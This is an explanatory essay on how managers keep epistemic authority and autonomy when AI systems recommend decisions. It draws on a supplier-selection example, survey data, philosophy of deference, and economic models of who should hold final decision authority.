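# How managers keep authority over knowledge when AI systems recommend decisions

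## What it means for a manager to keep authority over knowledge

Managers seldom base decisions on first-hand knowledge. They rely on credit reports, consultants' forecasts and colleagues' opinions of job candidates. AI systems now also forecast sales, score loan applicants, rank suppliers and draft recommendations, though company rules and the law still hold a person responsible for the decision. Epistemic authority is the authority to settle what counts as a good reason for choosing one option over another, which is different from being responsible for the choice. When a system supplies the options, the scores and often the reasons, it is no longer obvious that the manager has this authority.

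Suppose the procurement director of a company that makes industrial pumps needs a foundry to cast the pump housings for the next three years. The company's database lists 140 foundries. An AI system removes those that lack a quality certificate or fall below a minimum credit rating, scores the remaining 60, shows her the top five, and recommends the first. She reads the page and approves the recommended foundry.

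### Who controls the choice

The director has formal authority, which is the recognised right to make the final decision. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, regardless of who signs. Her claim to that is much weaker, partly because 135 foundries dropped out before she looked.

The scores matter at least as much as the filter. Suppose the system rates every foundry from 0 to 100 on price, delivery record and financial health, and weights the three at 50%, 30% and 20%. Foundry A has ratings of 95, 60 and 70, for a total of 79.5, and ranks ahead of Foundry B, which has 70, 90 and 80, for a total of 78. Moving ten percentage points of weight from price to delivery lowers A to 76 and raises B to 80, so the system now recommends B, though no fact about either foundry has changed. Whoever chose the weights therefore came close to choosing the foundry, and that may have been an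 analyst in the finance department two years ago, or the software vendor, whose default settings nobody changed. So when a manager loses real authority to the AI, a good part of it has usually gone to other people.

The director's own epistemic authority is her standing and her ability to settle what counts as good grounds for the decision. Here, that means settling questions like whether a late delivery is worse than a high price, and by how much. She can have standing without ability, or ability without standing. For example, she may have every right to change the weights but no idea what sensible weights would be, or she may have twenty years of experience with foundries but no access to the settings.

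An adviser can also have epistemic authority in another sense, which is that its advice is itself a reason to believe something. A good credit agency has this kind of authority, and the ranking may deserve it too. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026), an Italian survey of 610 people, describes this authority as something users confer on a system when they accept its outputs as convincing statements about what is true and therefore about what to do. The director can give the ranking considerable authority as a source and still keep her own, provided she decides how much weight it deserves and on which questions. She might accept its prediction of late deliveries but ignore its assessment of financial health because she knows the accounts are a year old.

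Autonomy is broader than either of these. It is a person's capacity to form and act on their own reasoned judgment and values. The director may feel that the company owes something to a local foundry that kept its lines running through a shortage, or she may refuse to buy from a firm with a bad safety record at any price. If the scoring omits such considerations and the process gives her no way to add them, she has lost some autonomy, even if the ranking is accurate on everything it covers.

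Often she cannot tell whether the scoring has such a column. Opacity means that users cannot see how a system reached its output. If the score is a weighted sum of three ratings, printing the weights on the page is an easy fix. But a model trained on ten years of contracts may have thousands of internal parameters, none of which would mean anything to her. And if a chatbot wrote the recommendation, the reasons it gives are also generated text and may not match the computation that put Foundry A first.

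### Trust, reliance and the two ways of going wrong

People often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion in discussions of AI advice. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so the director relies on the system when she acts on its advice, whatever she thinks of it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a person may consider a system trustworthy and still decline its advice on a particular task, or follow advice they distrust because company procedure leaves them little choice.

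In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who already used AI in their jobs. As Peck reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (2026), 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, against 16.3% of employees without managerial duties. Peck adds that these answers measure stated trust, not whether people follow AI's advice on big decisions. Batchelder's *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (2026) reports that executives were also 3.3 times as likely as ordinary workers to use AI output they doubted, which suggests that some rely on AI without trusting it. Carelessness is not the whole explanation, because executives were also more likely to say that they always or usually check the facts in AI output (81% against 71%). Brian Elliott,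 who co-led the survey, suspects that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. He also thinks that AI suits people who need summaries, while its gaps show up in the details their staff deal with. If he is right, the people with the most formal authority are badly placed to notice when AI's advice is wrong.

Whether a manager should rely on AI advice depends on the alternative. Suppose the director heard at a trade fair that Foundry A's chief metallurgist is about to leave. This is private information, which she knows and the system has no record of. If it is a serious warning and she still approves A because it tops the list, she over-relies, meaning she follows AI advice where her own judgment or another source would have been better. If she picks B because she enjoys dealing with its sales manager, and A would have served the company better, she under-relies, meaning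 she rejects advice she should have followed. Yasseri and colleagues connect these errors with two tendencies that psychologists have long studied. Automation bias is excessive confidence in automated recommendations, and algorithm aversion is the habit of discounting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few errors.

An override is any decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, so choosing B is an override whether the manager did it because of the metallurgist or the lunches. We can therefore learn little about the quality of anyone's judgment from a count of overrides, or from one bad contract, since a sound recommendation can turn out badly. To tell over-reliance from bad luck, an investigator needs many similar cases or a known right answer, and managers rarely have either.

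Agreement is even harder to interpret. The American investment firm General Atlantic has added a non-voting AI system called Ada to its five-person investment committee, and according to Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), Ada agrees with the team 80–90% of the time. That percentage would be the same whether the partners reach their own view first and Ada confirms it, they see Ada's view and find it persuasive, or some of them defer, which means accepting the recommendation because of its source, without weighing the deal themselves.

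### Where AI enters a decision

"AI" covers several kinds of tools, which affect a decision at different points. A decision can be split into framing the problem, comparing the options, committing to one and carrying it out.

Framing comes first and gets the least attention. A forecasting model predicts how many pumps the company will sell. That number sets the volume the foundry must be able to handle, which rules out small foundries before anyone has mentioned them. A chatbot that runs on a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) may write the first draft of the tender. If the draft specifies one foundry for three years, the director may never consider two foundries on shorter contracts.

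Scoring models are used mainly to compare options. Like forecasting models, they make predictions, here about late deliveries or bankruptcy, that eventually turn out right or wrong. Optimisers and recommenders also depend on a goal. An optimiser combines the predictions with a goal and some constraints to compute the best plan, for instance buying 70% of the castings from A and 30% from B at the lowest expected cost. A recommender ranks the options. In both cases somebody has already decided what "best" means, and delivery data can't show that they decided correctly. A director who accepts an optimiser's plan is therefore accepting a goal as well as the claims about the world that a forecast would give her, perhaps without noticing.

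Committing is the point at which formal authority counts, and here the rules around the system matter more than the kind of system. Yasseri and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends how to divide up work. Under one set of rules, staff may challenge what it proposes, and nothing takes effect until a manager agrees. Under another, its proposals stand automatically, and anyone who wants to depart from them has to give reasons. The technology is identical in both, yet its influence is much greater under the second set of rules. The pump company could do the same to its director with a single text box: "If you did not select the recommended supplier, explain why." Her right to choose would survive intact. But approving A would take one click and approving B would take an afternoon, plus an awkward conversation if B then delivered late. (A box that demanded reasons for every choice, including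 the recommended one, would treat the two alike.)

Once the contract exists, software can carry out much of it with no manager present. AI agents, systems that take actions as well as giving advice, can reorder castings or move a delivery. IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders, who estimated that AI already makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention and expected 48% by 2030. The figures cover only decisions a company can reduce to consistent rules; Business Today (2026) lists price updates, stock allocation and the rerouting of shipments among the typical ones. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they are executives' estimates and IBM sells AI systems and consulting. A manager has to exercise authority over the grounds for such decisions either beforehand, when someone writes the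 rules, or afterwards, when someone reviews the results.

### How widely managers use AI in decisions

The most direct figures on strategic decisions come from a Capgemini Research Institute survey of 500 top executives in August and September 2025. In the survey, 17% said they actively used AI to support or inform strategic decisions, and 42% said they did so selectively. When AI contradicts their judgment, only 1% said they follow its recommendation and 16% said they override it. Most of the others go back to the AI to explain their reasoning or run the analysis again, and 27% take the matter to their team. Capgemini is a consultancy that sells AI services, and few executives would want to say that they follow AI over their own judgment. The survey also concerned choices on the scale of mergers and market entry, which would seldom include a contract for pump housings.

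The overall amount of use is smaller than such figures might suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives from representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI at all, and the average was about an hour and a half for all purposes, including emails. Among the British executives, the average had risen from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, so it is probably higher by late 2026. Hours are also a poor guide to influence, since our director needs perhaps five minutes with her ranked list to settle three years of castings.

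### The price of independent judgment

The difficulty begins when the system is better than the director at picking foundries. If it were worse, she could ignore it and lose nothing.

Suppose a manager has to choose between two foundries 100 times. The system picks the better one 90 times, and she would pick it 80 times working alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 26 cases. The system will be right in 18 of these and she will be right in 8. She makes 80 good choices if she always follows her own judgment and 90 if she always follows the system, but always following the system means accepting 8 mistakes that she would have caught.

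To beat 90, she has to tell the 8 from the 18. Say she overrides the system only when she has private information, as in the metallurgist example, and that this happens in eight of the disagreements. If she is right in six of them, she gains six good choices and loses two, which brings her to 94. That is better than either could do alone, and it is the best argument for keeping her in the process. But to know where she disagreed, she had to examine all 100 cases closely enough to form her own view. At two days a case, that is 200 working days for four better contracts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a bad foundry costs.

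Assuming that her mistakes are unrelated to the system's also overstates her contribution. If she works from the same delivery records as the system, she will tend to be wrong where it is wrong, so there will be fewer than eight errors she can catch. Real pairs of people and machines often fall short of the 94. Yasseri and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who found that combinations of humans and AI did better on average than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, particularly in decision-making tasks.

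A director who always follows the system and never forms her own view cannot tell when it starts to go wrong, for instance because a change in energy prices has made last year's data on foundries useless. Her own judgment may also get worse, because her record of 80 out of 100 comes from when she was still doing the work and may not last once she stops. The hundred cases do not show these risks, which is partly why always following the system looks attractive. Some philosophers think that deferring to a better judge is simply rational.

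She also has to answer for the choice. When Foundry B asks why it lost, or when the housings crack and the board wants an explanation, she can report that A scored 79.5 points and B scored 78. If they then ask why price counted for half the score, she needs her own answer.

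## When a decision-maker should defer to an AI recommendation

The case for deferring to a better judge comes from a theory of political authority, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained with the example of an arbitrator. Two people take a dispute to a third, who hears both sides and gives a ruling. If one of them then weighs the ruling against the arguments, he counts the arguments twice, since the arbitrator has already considered them. The ruling should instead replace the arguments as his reason for acting. Raz called this pre-emption and defended it for cases where people act better on the reasons that apply to them by obeying an authority than by deciding for themselves.

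In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. Suppose the procurement director has good grounds for thinking the AI system forecasts late deliveries better than she does. If it forecasts a late delivery from the foundry, that forecast becomes her reason for expecting one. She still has her own impressions of the foundry, but she stops using them to decide whether the delivery will be late.

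Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view, applied to AI, "AI Preemptionism" and traces the main argument for it to Raz and Zagzebski. According to this argument, if a source has a track record of being reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by adopting its view, and mixing in your own opinion risks making the result worse.

Jennifer Lackey and other critics hold what philosophers call the total-evidence view, that a person should treat an authority's word as evidence, often very weighty evidence, and add it to whatever else she knows. Lackey worries about people who trust bad authorities. Someone raised in a community with irrational standards may trust its leaders completely, and once their word has replaced her own reasons, she has no way left to discover that they are wrong.

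Pre-emption is also hard to reconcile with how people identify an authority in the first place. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) notes that they have to use evidence to do this before they can believe things on its authority. So the director cannot set aside her own judgment entirely. Somebody has to decide that the system deserves deference, and notice if it stops deserving it.

### How often an override would be right

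The two views are closer than they sound, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the director has to predict whether a foundry will deliver its first castings on time. She is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. In 100 such cases, both will be right in 63 and both will be wrong in 3. They will disagree in the other 34. The AI will be right in 27 of those (79%) and the director in 7 (21%), so an override will usually be wrong.

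If she never overrides the forecast, she gets 90 predictions right. If she overrides it in one disagreement out of five, chosen only on a hunch, she gets 86, and if she overrides it in every disagreement, she gets 70. Even occasional overriding lowers her accuracy, as the track-record argument predicts. In an ordinary case, the total-evidence view also leads her to accept the forecast, because weighing two opinions properly means giving more weight to the more accurate one, and with only two possible answers, the opinion with more weight always determines the choice.

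The director's overrides are probably right less often than this, because she and the AI use some of the same delivery records and will share some mistakes. If their accuracies stay the same but both are wrong in 6 cases out of 100 instead of 3, the director alone is right in 4 cases instead of 7, and the AI alone in 24 instead of 27. An override is then right 14% of the time. Each additional shared error lowers both counts by one, which is a much larger proportional loss for the director because her count is smaller. If she were wrong every time the AI was, no override would be right.

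The same arithmetic favours her when she has private information. Say she is 95% accurate about foundries she has visited in the past month, while the AI is still 90% accurate. In 100 cases of this sort, she will be right and the AI wrong in 9.5, and the reverse will happen in 4.5. An override is then right 68% of the time. In general, if *m* is the manager's accuracy and *a* is the AI's, and their errors are independent,

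share of overrides that are right = *m*(1 − *a*) / [*m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*a*]

Her overrides are more likely to be right than wrong only when *m* is greater than *a*, even if her errors overlap with the AI's. So her information can be relevant and unavailable to the AI without justifying an override. If a visit raised her accuracy from 70% to 85%, a large gain, 61% of her overrides would still be wrong.

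However, the AI may be less accurate than usual when it lacks an important fact. If its accuracy drops to 80% in those cases and the manager's is 95%, she is right in 83% of her overrides.

The manager also has to recognise these cases before she knows who is right. "Foundries I visited last month" is a usable rule for this, but "foundries I feel sure about" is less promising because people feel sure for many reasons. These accuracies are assumptions, and only records of actual overrides can show how accurate real managers are.

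### Whether an AI system can be an authority

So far this section has treated the AI as a source with a known error rate. Many philosophers think authority requires more than that. On the usual definition, an epistemic authority is someone who knows or understands much more about a subject than we do and shares that knowledge by telling us. On most accounts, large language models have no beliefs and therefore know nothing, which seems to rule them out. Yet people seem to deal with them much as laypeople deal with experts. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) takes up this puzzle. According to *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025), Hauswald sees three ways to resolve it: deny that the models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition.

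Hauswald redefines deference, observing that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or do not tell anyone anything. On his account, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as signs that something is true, and as strong enough evidence to believe it. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected to the truth. A forecasting model could meet that standard without understanding anything about foundries.

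Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, objects that if being a reliable sign of the truth were enough to make something an authority, a tree's rings would be an authority on its age. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that high predictive accuracy amounts to genuine expertise, and opposes the view that people would be obliged to rely on a highly accurate system. Mizrahi adds two objections specific to language models. If they are "bullshit machines", their outputs are not dependable signs of the truth, and since they cannot take responsibility for what they produce, they do not deserve the respect we give to authorities.

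The word "authority" matters less to a manager than this dispute suggests. Anyone who wants to know a tree's age should count its rings, whatever we call them, and anyone can compare a model's forecasts with what happened, however the model produced them. But the rings have no bearing on whether to cut the tree down. Similarly, a track record can support the forecast "Foundry A will deliver on time", which is true or false, but the recommendation "Choose Foundry A" follows from such forecasts only after someone has decided how much punctuality matters. Hauswald's definition fits the forecast much better than the recommendation.

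A decision-maker may also have to explain the choice to other people. Hila (2025) distinguishes justification that a person can follow for herself, which Hila treats as the more robust standard of rationality, from justification that comes from a reliable way of transmitting knowledge. Reliable transmission is enough for Hauswald's kind of deference, but a director who has to tell a losing bidder why price counted for half the score needs a justification she can follow herself.

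### Deferring by default

Lange argues that opacity makes deference riskier even when a system is very accurate. A user impressed by the system's record may assume that it has already taken her own reasons into account. An opaque system also gives few outward signs of trouble, whereas a human expert may hesitate, contradict himself or depart from the methods of his profession. If the system gives only a verdict, a user who gives up her own reasons has none to replace them. For example, a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without an explanation may not know which features of the case counted most.

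Lange uses these points against pre-emption, but opacity is also a problem for the total-evidence view. Suppose the director remembers that Foundry A delivered late twice last winter. If those deliveries are in the system's data, they have presumably lowered A's score already, and she counts them twice by marking A down again. If they are missing, she should mark A down. With an opaque system, she may not know which is true. A list of the system's input data would settle most such questions, even if nobody can explain how the model combines the data.

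Lange's own proposal is a version of the total-evidence view. Users should defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, and withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system. For example, the pump company may want castings in an alloy that it has never bought before.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, perhaps because the system keeps overrating new foundries.
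- A comparably reliable source disagrees, whether human or AI.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the news that the chief metallurgist is leaving.

Outside these situations, the director accepts the output, so in practice this is closer to pre-emption than the name "total evidence" suggests. The condition about new reasons also looks too permissive if it lets her override the AI whenever she has such reasons. The director who improves from 70% to 85% after a visit has reasons that the AI did not consider, but she should still usually follow its recommendation. New reasons are better treated as grounds for looking again. Lange suggests that the user might give the new information to the AI and ask for an updated assessment, which would often be the easiest way to find out whether the information matters.

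Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify for this default. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and a way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close, but a supplier-ranking tool falls far short if nobody has compared its rankings with actual deliveries.

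### When nobody can check the answer

A company can check predictions of late deliveries against its records, but it can't check advice on whether to use one foundry or two in the same way, because it only sees the results of the option it picked. If the director asks a language model this question, she has no accuracy rate by which to judge its answer, so the track-record argument doesn't apply.

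Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging an LLM's recommendation by how well it holds up when the circumstances vary. They call this its warrant and divide it into four levels. A recommendation has no warrant if it lacks support in the situation the user described. It has conditional warrant if it holds in that situation but fails in some reasonable, more specific version of it. It has basic warrant if it holds in every such version but fails in some broader or related situation, and strong warrant if it holds in all of these.

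Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour. They ask the model the same question ten more times. Then they change the wording without changing the decision, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better. Finally, they ask eight narrower versions of the question and eight broader or related ones. If the model reverses its recommendation on a repeat or a rewording, the recommendation has no warrant. If the first reversal comes in a narrower version, the warrant is conditional, and if reversals come only in broader or related versions, it is basic. If the model never reverses its recommendation, the warrant is strong.

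The pattern of reversals may be more useful to the director than the grade. If the model recommends using one foundry but switches when she lists "two foundries" first, its answer gives her no reason to choose either option. If its answer changes only for castings that take months to replace, she knows what to find out before she decides. Vardi and Sedoc also point out that a model's answer may change because the options are close, in which case the director may not need to spend another week on the choice.

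Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 two-option questions that had no readily checkable answer. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The models' stated confidence was unreliable. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue. Two models reported 100% confidence, but both changed their answers when the researchers repeated the question and when they reworded it.

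Vardi and Sedoc tested the grades by having about 21 people answer each question. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. Vardi and Sedoc also compared the grades on 40 questions with the correct levels, which experts had set or checked beforehand. The average grades followed the experts' order for all six models tested, though for one the trend was too weak to rule out chance. The grades matched the experts' levels exactly in only 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the model.

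Agreement among people is an unreliable standard, however. Participants split 14 to 8 when asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a model with a fixed bias could also give the same wrong answer every time and show strong warrant on everything. And because the test can include only a limited number of variations, a recommendation may look better supported than it is. The director therefore has good reason to hold back after a failed test, but a much weaker reason to go ahead after a perfect score.

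### Autonomy within a domain of skill

Even advice that deserves deference can affect the person who follows it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines "domain-specific autonomy", a person's capacity to govern her own actions within a particular area of skill. Its two components are skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments in that area, and authentic value-formation, which is the capacity to develop values and preferences there that are really one's own. A doctor might lose either one at work without becoming less autonomous in the rest of her life.

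They worry more about losing control over decisions and values than about losing skills, and they do not treat every loss as a harm. For example, a programmer who gets worse at coding alone but produces better programs with an AI assistant may have nothing to regret.

Users' competence suffers immediately when a tool gives no sign that it is failing. Radiologists using an MRI scanner can see when a patient has not held their breath, so they know the image will be inaccurate. But a wrong forecast from an AI system usually looks like a right one. Users then have trouble judging when to rely on it and when to slow down, which in the earlier calculation means they cannot pick out the cases where the AI is weak. Buijsman and colleagues add that competence may also decline over the years as people practise less.

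A manager can act against her own values in a single decision without realizing it. For example, a hiring manager who is committed to treating applicants fairly may reduce 250 applications to five or six with a filter she doesn't know is biased. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about slow changes in the values themselves. They argue that a change can be authentic only if the person is able to become aware of it, since otherwise she cannot ask whether it fits who she is.

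Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model biased towards one side. Their posts tended to reflect its bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it did not. This shows that an assistant can shift an opinion without the person noticing. A lasting change in professional values would be a much bigger change, and Buijsman and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Still, a director who sees price count for half the score every week might come to feel that half is the natural share.

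Their design measures follow from these problems. To protect competence, they recommend warnings when there is a specific reason to doubt an output, for example because the case is unlike anything in the training data. They also discuss NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It can count painkillers that the patient bought for a pet, so a supporting system could point out prescriptions from vets. (A warning is of limited use if acting on it is dangerous, and doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may risk their licences.)

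Buijsman and colleagues would also give people and AI separate tasks instead of asking people to correct the AI's work. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and the patient went for further tests if either raised a concern. This was more efficient than using two radiologists and found more cancers. The pump company could similarly have the director write down her own choice before she sees the ranking, and send disagreements to a colleague. That should also keep her from adopting the AI's errors, which matters because shared errors make overrides worse. Where people and AI have to work on the same task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people regularly practice without the AI.

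To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues propose small interruptions that prompt users to reflect, and systems that adapt to the user's values. For example, the director might have to set the weights for price and delivery herself before the system shows her any foundries. They acknowledge that the evidence for most of these measures is thin. They know of no results on whether AI-specific training helps people cope with hidden failures, and they call for more research on warnings and interruptions.

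### Whether autonomy is worth worse decisions

Protecting a manager's autonomy may lead to worse decisions, and other people will usually suffer the consequences. If the director overrides the AI in ordinary cases, she will be wrong nearly four times for every time she is right. Customers will get their pumps late, and assembly workers will be left without parts. The company gave her the job for their benefit and its own, so her wish to use her own judgment seems to deserve little more weight than a surgeon's preference for a technique that kills more patients. For ordinary forecasts, this objection is hard to answer.

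Some philosophers would reply that the director cannot hand over her responsibility. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. If that is right, somebody at the company has to take responsibility for the recommendation. But the director can do this without judging every case, just as the head of a hospital answers for thousands of blood tests without repeating them. She needs a good reason to follow the system in general, which includes knowing its record and limits.

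The director has a stronger case for overriding the AI when her objection is about values, because accuracy cannot settle what a company should care about. Delivery data cannot determine how much more to pay for a punctual supplier, or whether the company owes something to the local foundry that helped it through a shortage. If she overrides for a reason like this, the 21% figure does not apply to her, because she and the AI are not answering the same factual question. But she could cite "values" to justify almost any override, including one she makes because she likes Foundry B's sales manager. Setting the weights and exceptions before the ranking appears, then applying them to every foundry, helps prevent this.

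Counting disagreements with an AI can help a director detect a fall in its accuracy. Suppose energy prices change and the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while the director's stays at 70%. If their errors are still independent, her overrides are now right 61% of the time instead of 21%, so always deferring has become a bad rule. She may not learn this from late deliveries until months afterwards. But she and the AI will also disagree in 46 cases out of 100 instead of 34, and she can count those disagreements without knowing who is right.

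To do this, she has to keep forming her own view before she sees the forecast, but only in a random sample of cases. With a sample of 100, chance alone would produce 46 or more disagreements only about 1% of the time. But she cannot tell from the count whether the AI's accuracy or her own has changed. She would get the same 46 if the AI were as good as ever and her own accuracy had dropped to 55%, so she would still have to find out how the disputed deliveries turned out.

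## Economic models of who should make the final decision

The calculations so far treated the director's accuracy as fixed. But whether she is right 70% of the time or 55% depends partly on how much work she puts in, and she may put in less if the AI usually determines the decision anyway. Economic models of this problem began with a model of bosses and subordinates.

### Formal and real authority

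*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a boss and a subordinate who have to pick one project from several that look alike at first. Either can do research, which takes effort and may reveal what the projects are worth. Some projects are so bad that someone uninformed would rather do nothing than pick at random. The subordinate recommends the project he likes best, which is good for the boss but often not her best option.

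The boss picks her favourite option if her own research has succeeded. Otherwise, she approves her subordinate's proposal, because it is better than nothing and another choice could easily be worse. She still has formal authority, but the subordinate then has real authority. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is an uninformed boss's best choice. The director who approves Foundry A from a list of five is in much the same position, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that choose the options for managers.

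If the boss researches everything herself, she overrules her subordinate more often, which makes his research worth less to him, so he does less of it. If she gives him formal authority, he works harder, but she loses control over the choice. Being too busy to interfere has a similar effect, which is why Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a sense, the best organisations always keep their bosses overloaded. They also expect bosses to keep the decisions they already understand well, since a subordinate's initiative adds little there.

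### An AI that does the owner's research

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the boss's research with an AI's. The boss becomes an owner who does no research, and the manager is the human subordinate. The owner decides whether the manager or the AI gets the final say.

The owner settles that first. The director then chooses how hard to work, before she knows whether the AI has found anything. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports its findings, which the other can verify, and the one with the final say picks a project. The model needs only a few quantities:

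- *E* is the probability that the AI learns what every project is worth. When it does, it picks the owner's favourite.
- *e* is the director's effort, which equals her own probability of learning the same thing. It costs her *g*(*e*).
- *B* is what the owner's favourite project is worth to the owner, and *b* is what the director's favourite is worth to her.
- *α* is the fraction of *B* that the owner gets from the director's favourite, and *β* is the fraction of *b* that she gets from the owner's. If both are 1, they want the same thing.

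Under human authority, the director picks her favourite if her research succeeds. If it fails, she accepts the AI's pick, if there is one. The payoffs are

owner: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

director: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*)

Under AI authority, the AI's pick stands whenever it has one, and the director's research matters only when the AI comes up empty:

owner: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

director: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

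She works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in. With *g*′(*e*) for the cost of that last bit of effort, this gives

human authority: (1 − *βE*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

AI authority: (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

A better AI reduces the human's effort whether she or the AI has final authority. Under AI authority, her research is wasted whenever the AI succeeds. Under human authority, nobody can overrule her, but she has less to lose by failing. If she learns nothing, she can still take the AI's pick, which is worth *βb* to her. This fallback is more attractive the better the AI is and the more she likes its choices. Athey and colleagues call this falling asleep at the wheel, and an experiment with recruiters has since tested it.

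### A worked example

Suppose effort *e* costs *e*²/2, *B* and *b* are both 1, *α* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.5. The owner then gains nearly as much from the director's favourite foundry as from the owner's own favourite, but the director gains only half as much from the owner's favourite as from hers. The director's effort is 1 − 0.5*E* under human authority and 1 − *E* under AI authority.

| AI's chance of success (*E*) | Effort, human authority | Owner's payoff, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Owner's payoff, AI authority |
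|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.799 | 0.56 | 0.722 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.810 | 0.40 | 0.744 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.860 | 0.20 | 0.836 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0 | 1.000 |

At *E* = 0.6 the owner does better by leaving the final say with the director, 0.81 against 0.744. At 0.9 the AI should have it, 0.909 against 0.90. The changeover comes at 0.875. (The working paper also prints a shortcut condition for this cost function, which would give the AI the final say at every value of *E*. One of its ratios is upside down, so the figures here come directly from the payoffs.)

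In this model, the only reason to let the director decide is that she works harder when she does. The AI's choices are always at least as good for the owner as hers. If she put in effort of 0.70 at *E* = 0.6 whoever had the final say, the owner would get 0.852 under AI authority and 0.81 under hers. The argument therefore doesn't support giving authority to a manager who would work just as hard without it.

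The table also shows that a better AI can make the owner worse off. Under AI authority, the owner's payoff falls from 0.90 with no AI to about 0.72 at *E* = 0.44, because the AI's successes don't make up for the drop in the director's effort. The payoff doesn't return to 0.90 until *E* reaches 0.89. Under human authority, it falls only to about 0.80.

This result depends heavily on how good the director is without the AI, and the example assumes that she always finds the answer on her own. If *b* is 0.5, she finds it only half the time, and the owner gets 0.45 with no AI. At *E* = 0.6, the owner gets 0.705 under human authority and 0.672 under AI authority. Every improvement in the AI now helps the owner, although the changeover stays at 0.875. So the argument for leaving the final say with the director still holds when she is less capable, but the owner no longer has a reason to go without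 the AI. Athey and colleagues state more generally that the owner always wants a better AI if the human's interests are far enough from the owner's, or if the human's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

### Four types of AI, including a deliberately worse one

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should have the final say and whether the owner would want a better system. With replacement AI, the AI decides, and the owner wants it to be as good as possible so that the human is eventually unnecessary. With augmentation AI, the human decides, and the owner still benefits from a better system because the human's interests are close to the owner's and her effort doesn't fall much as the AI improves. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) gives the example of a system that ranks loan or job applications but leaves the decision to staff.

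One of the other two types is called unreliable AI. The AI makes the final decision, but the owner deliberately makes it succeed less often than it could. The example above doesn't support this, because the owner's payoff falls and then rises as the AI improves. The best choice there is either no AI or the best one available. A moderately reliable AI makes sense only if the human's effort collapses suddenly.

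Suppose the director can either investigate fully, which reduces her payoff by 0.3, or not at all. Under AI authority with *E* = 0.65, her findings matter 35% of the time, so investigating is worth it, and the owner gets 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.965. If *E* rises to 0.75, her findings matter only 25% of the time, so she stops investigating and the owner gets 0.75. The owner would then need an AI that succeeds more than 96.5% of the time to do better than before. This all-or-nothing choice may describe someone deciding whether to open a file at all, but the owner would have to know roughly how reliable the AI can become before that person stops investigating.

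Antagonistic AI leaves the final decision with the human but sometimes recommends options she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid ending up with them. In the first example, *E* = 0.6 and the director is in charge. If half of the AI's recommendations are for a project worth 0.9 to the owner but only 0.1 to the director, her effort rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and the owner's payoff rises from 0.81 to 0.84.

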